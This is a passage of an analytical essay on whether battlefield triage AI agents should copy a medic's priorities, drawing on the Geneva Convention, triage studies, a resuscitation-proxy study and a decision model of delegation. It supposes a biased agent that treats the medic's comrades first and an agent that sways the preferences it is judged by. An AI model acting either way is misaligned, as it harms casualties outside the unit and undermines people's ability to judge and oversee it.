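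Even when a choice has no single right answer, some answers can be wrong. If several are acceptable, fairness may be a reason for everyone to use the same one, because otherwise A's chance of treatment depends on whose agent reaches him. Supporters of matching can reply that it already depends on which medic reaches him. That reply is good when one agent serves one medic, but weaker if an army copies her profile into a hundred agents or could easily give them all a common rule.

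In *Position*, Keswani and colleagues argue that some people will refuse to let an AI stand in for them unless it reasons as they do, and an agent can't help people if they won't use it. They discuss the opposing view that trust should depend mainly on performance, and accept that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but say some users will want more when the stakes are high. However, users' willingness to delegate could also justify indulging their prejudices, since a medic who favours her own unit may well prefer an agent that does the same.

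Exact matching may not be necessary. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Borders and others in which medics would delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, as long as the level of risk stayed within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured his own group. So an agent that won our medic's trust by favouring her unit could lose the trust of the medics she works with.

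The claim about saving time and lives has the least evidence, because the triage trials measured ratings and choices, not survival. It is plausible when one medic has forty casualties, since a reasonable decision made quickly may save more lives than a perfect one made too late. But an agent following an official protocol would be just as fast. Matching the agent to medics' priorities saves additional lives only if it leads them to delegate more decisions and the agent makes those decisions better than they would have.

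### Favouring one's own unit

Article 12 of *Geneva Convention (I)*, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, bars discrimination by nationality, race, religion, political opinion and similar criteria. It also says that "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The International Committee of the Red Cross concludes that nationality cannot justify treating someone first. Belonging to the medic's unit is not a medical reason either, so an agent that treated her comrade's broken arm first would break the rule, however closely it followed her priorities.

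One could object that soldiers owe each other loyalty, and that they take risks partly because they expect their medic to come for them. But the rule also protects medics. *Whose side are you on?* (Reade, 2023) explains that armies have agreed since the mid-1800s not to target medical staff, in return for those staff treating patients by clinical need alone. Our medic cannot waive that condition by herself, because other medics depend on it too.

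Medics can find it hard to stay impartial. *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel* includes an interview with a doctor whose team had to help a village ten days after a bomb destroyed one of their armoured medical vehicles. The team suspected the villagers of planting the bomb. Other doctors described criticism from combat troops, and even from their own subordinates, for treating detainees to the same standard as French casualties. Researchers who profiled a doctor under that kind of pressure might mistake its influence for one of her priorities.

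The Convention still allows some matching. Saving the most lives and treating the most critical casualty both depend on medical facts, although the Convention's word "urgent" seems to favour the latter. *Allocating scarce medical resources during armed conflict* argues that clinical need is a defensible principle but not always the most important one when supplies run short. An agent could therefore follow our medic's view about A and B but ignore her view about comrades.

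### Favouring those who are not to blame

Merit is harder to dismiss, because many people think a victim deserves help before the attacker. According to +972 Magazine's *Violence sparks medical ethics fight in Israel*, a 2008 Israeli Medical Association clause let medical staff treat victims first on the principle that "charity begins at home". The association removed the clause after Physicians for Human Rights complained that it violated medical neutrality. JTA's *New Israeli ethics guidelines call for treating terrorist first in some cases* reports that paramedics must now treat the most severely injured first, even if that is the attacker.

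In *Second thoughts about who is first*, Gold and Strous question the conventional approach. BioEdge's *Terrorism and triage* summarises them as arguing that neutrality about values can itself lead to injustice. International law may not settle the matter. *Attitudes of nurses, paramedics, and medics towards security prisoners* notes that the Geneva Convention covers enemy fighters but that no similar instructions exist for terrorists.

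However, the old Israeli clause on putting one's own people first was a poor way to reward innocence. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Terror triage* points out that, taken literally, it would mean sorting the wounded by race and religion. A Jewish attacker would then be treated before his non-Jewish victims. The clause confuses affiliation with merit, which is one reason to measure the two separately.

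The association also had a practical reason for the change. "Doctors are not judges," it explained in TheBlaze's *Israel Medical Association priority first aid must go to the worst injured* (2015), and they can easily make mistakes about who is who in a mass-casualty event. Scenario probes usually remove this uncertainty by telling the medic who is to blame. At a real scene, an agent might see a wounded man holding a knife and not know whether he attacked someone or took the knife from the attacker. A medic's high merit score reflects what she would do when certain of guilt, so it doesn't justify letting an agent act on a guess. Even someone persuaded by Gold and Strous could want the agent to leave blame out of its decisions.

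### The institution's values

Designers could give the agent the institution's values instead of the medic's, but institutions also depart from clinical need. Bricknell (2026), in *Clinical Partnering*, discusses a case from the war in Afghanistan, where coalition policy was to send local casualties to a local military hospital with worse care than the coalition's own. A helicopter crew ignored the policy and took a patient to the coalition hospital. The crew's priorities were closer to the Convention than the policy was, and an agent that enforced the policy would have overruled them.

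Bricknell, a former head of the UK's military medical services, thinks the policy can be ethical. Local clinicians need to treat patients to build their skills, so the health system may benefit even if some patients do worse. But he wants leaders to record the purpose of such a policy, consider outside ethical review and let crews depart from it in extreme cases. These conditions would also suit any rule that an agent enforces.

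Some institutional priorities are also strategic. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* describes military hospitals that admitted sick civilians when beds were free, partly to gain goodwill and intelligence. An agent trained on the hospitals' admissions could learn that a patient's political usefulness matters.

Institutions have an advantage over a medic at the scene because they can debate a rule beforehand, but they don't always do so. Bioethics Today's *Wartime Homefront Medical Ethics* recounts that after the October 7 attack, Israel's health system improvised solutions to several dilemmas, and public opinion influenced some of those solutions.

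### An agent that speaks for the patient

A and B cannot settle who goes first by stating their wishes, since both presumably want treatment. But each can say what he would count as a benefit. The medic may give B a lower priority because he will never walk again, while B thinks such a life is well worth living. B's view of whether that life is worth living should count for more than the medic's.

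He may be unconscious, though, so someone or something would have to speak for him. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) studied this in advance care planning, where people record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 40 or over, trained an agent that used GPT-4o, now an old model. They told it which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life. For each one, they first chose whether they would want resuscitation, then saw what the agent recommended and why.

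Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). But in nine of those, they had first chosen the opposite of what the agent recommended, so the agent matched their original choices only 56 times (75%). A rule that gave everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 times. That rule requires already knowing participants' answers, but the comparison suggests that knowing the individual added little.

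Human proxies are also far from perfect. Sim and colleagues cite evidence that they misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, but that figure comes from different tasks and can't be compared directly with the agent's result. One participant, whose mother had wanted a quiet death, told the doctor something else in the panic of her final hours.

Participants imagined four roles for the agent: drawing out their values, helping them practise hard decisions, acting as a legal proxy, and acting as a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. One woman would have trusted the agent over a doctor or relatives who might want to keep her alive no matter what. Another participant thought the decision too painful for a bot to make, although he had agreed with the agent in four of the five scenarios. A third complained that the agent was too agreeable and should have challenged him.

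Sim and colleagues favour an intermediate role for the agent, as an advocate that presents the patient's values and earlier reasoning while humans keep oversight. In triage, B's advocate could tell the medic that B would accept life in a wheelchair, but it would have no special standing to argue that B should go before A.

### Habits and considered judgement

The medic's own priorities still matter where the rules and the patients' wishes leave a choice open. But the priorities her choices reveal may differ from the ones she would defend, and it isn't obvious which are hers. *Position* gives the example of a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but mostly picks graduates of elite universities. Keswani and colleagues think an agent should follow reasoning that people endorse, "not just patterns they exhibit".

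They also surveyed 150 Americans online and analysed 142 responses. Participants compared three kinds of equally accurate AI: one that reasons like a thoughtful, informed person, one that explains itself but reasons in an unfamiliar way, and one that can't explain itself. Most (86.6%) could imagine a situation where they would prefer the first kind. A clear majority preferred it in 5 of 16 areas, including moral advice, medical allocation, bail and military targeting.

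It is easy to imagine one such situation, and "a thoughtful, informed person" need not share the participant's own priorities. The answers about kidney allocation and self-driving cars are more relevant. More than a quarter of participants considered it essential that the AI decide as they would "with sufficient time and information", and about another quarter considered it very desirable. More than half also considered it essential or very desirable that the AI correct systematic errors or biases, which would move an agent away from a person's habits.

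Participants rated how much different factors affect their trust in an AI agent, on a scale from 0 to 5. Whether the agent decides as they would want mattered more in high-stakes settings than in low-stakes ones, but only by 0.37 points, compared with 0.80 for whether it gives a clear explanation. Keswani and colleagues add that none of this is enough to justify using AI in these areas.

If the medic's answers show that she favours her comrades, designers could show her the pattern and ask whether she wants the agent to copy it. She might be surprised and disown it. She might have a reason that the probes missed, such as knowing the comrades' medical histories. Or she might defend the preference, but the Convention would still rule it out.

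She could also give a respectable answer that she would never act on. The agent would then follow a standard higher than her own behaviour, but that may be what she wants. Similarly, people use checklists because they know they forget things when they are tired. The greater risk is that she overlooks something at a desk that she would notice in the field, so she should be able to revise her answer after real missions.

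The triage trials matched agents to the choices medics made in the probes, so they don't show whether medics would trust an agent that followed their considered judgement as much as one that matched their habits.

### Trust and trustworthiness

An agent that shares the medic's wish to save the most lives can still choose the wrong casualty if it overestimates B's chances of survival. Their shared priority may also make the medic slower to catch the mistake, since people in Li and Xu's experiment preferred an adviser similar to themselves even on questions of fact.

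The usual remedy is to calibrate trust, so that people rely on a system only as much as it deserves. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this works only for well-defined problems, because it requires a correct answer and a stable standard for judging the system. Predicting survival in triage is one such problem, because researchers can compare an agent's estimates with what happened to the casualties, and the medic can learn how far to trust them. But no later outcome will show whether she should have prioritized the worst off.

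An AI can also change the preferences by which people judge it. The nine changes of mind in the resuscitation study may be an example. The agent may have raised something those participants had overlooked, or it may just have sounded convincing, and either would count as a success in the 86.7% agreement figure. Researchers could ask the same people again a week later without the agent. One participant sensibly said that her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the agent.

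Benk and Sokol also point out that delegating is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can follow a rule, for instance, or take small steps that keep their options open. The medic might rely on the agent for survival estimates and on a protocol for the order of treatment. She might also spend thirty seconds putting a tourniquet on A before going to B, if that would keep both alive long enough for her to reconsider.

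### Delegating to an agent with different values

People routinely delegate decisions to doctors and financial advisers whose priorities differ from theirs, because these experts know more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out when this makes sense for AI, considering how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

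Being willing to delegate every possible decision requires a great deal of trust. Even if the agent shares all her values, the medic must meet this condition for any quantity X and any threshold t:

E_medic[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

E stands for an expected value. For example, if she learns that the agent puts A's chance of survival at 30% or more, her own estimate must also be at least 30%. If the agent's values may differ from hers, she must also be prepared to agree with its preference between any two actions once she knows its beliefs and values.

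Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. She should do it if the expected loss from the agent's mistakes, judged by her own values, is no greater than the expected loss from hers:

L(agent) ≤ L(medic)

Suppose she wants to save as many lives as possible, and each wrong choice between two casualties loses 0.3 lives on average. Under pressure, she chooses wrongly 20% of the time. The agent chooses wrongly 5% of the time, except when exactly one casualty belongs to her unit. In these mixed cases it always treats the comrade, which is wrong half the time. The table shows the expected lives lost to wrong choices per 100 decisions.

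| Share of mixed cases | Medic decides all | Agent decides all | Medic decides mixed cases, agent decides the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

If she has to delegate all the decisions or none, she should delegate them when fewer than a third of the cases are mixed. The same agent could therefore be worth using at her unit's own base but not at an incident involving several units. In both settings, it is better to delegate only the other cases if she has time to decide the mixed ones herself.

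She may not know whether the agent has this bias. If half the cases are mixed and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is unbiased, with a 5% error rate on every kind of case, she can expect to lose about 4.9 lives by delegating everything. That is fewer than the 6.0 she can expect to lose by deciding herself, so under the rule she should delegate. But testing the agent on a few mixed cases first could save her from a serious mistake.

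The agent's reach can change the result again. If the agent can direct bystanders at a second site with no medic, the alternative to its decision may be no treatment at all, and even a badly matched agent could help. Herrmann and colleagues warn, however, that greater reach can expose an agent to worse problems and more harmful options. They also assume that both sides follow consistent preferences, which they accept is often untrue of AI systems. The error rates in a calculation like this one would have to come from tests in the setting where the medic will use the agent.

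The calculation also leaves out who bears the losses. When 20% of cases are mixed, the agent makes 14 wrong choices in every 100 and the medic makes 20, so delegating everything saves lives overall. But 10 of the agent's 14 mistakes leave a stranger untreated in favour of a comrade who had less to gain. A medic who shared the bias would not count all of these as mistakes. Under the Convention's rule, the agent shouldn't decide mixed cases on this basis, even when doing so saves more lives. Hiding unit membership from the agent would address the problem more directly, and if its error rate in mixed cases then fell to 5%, the medic could delegate those as well.
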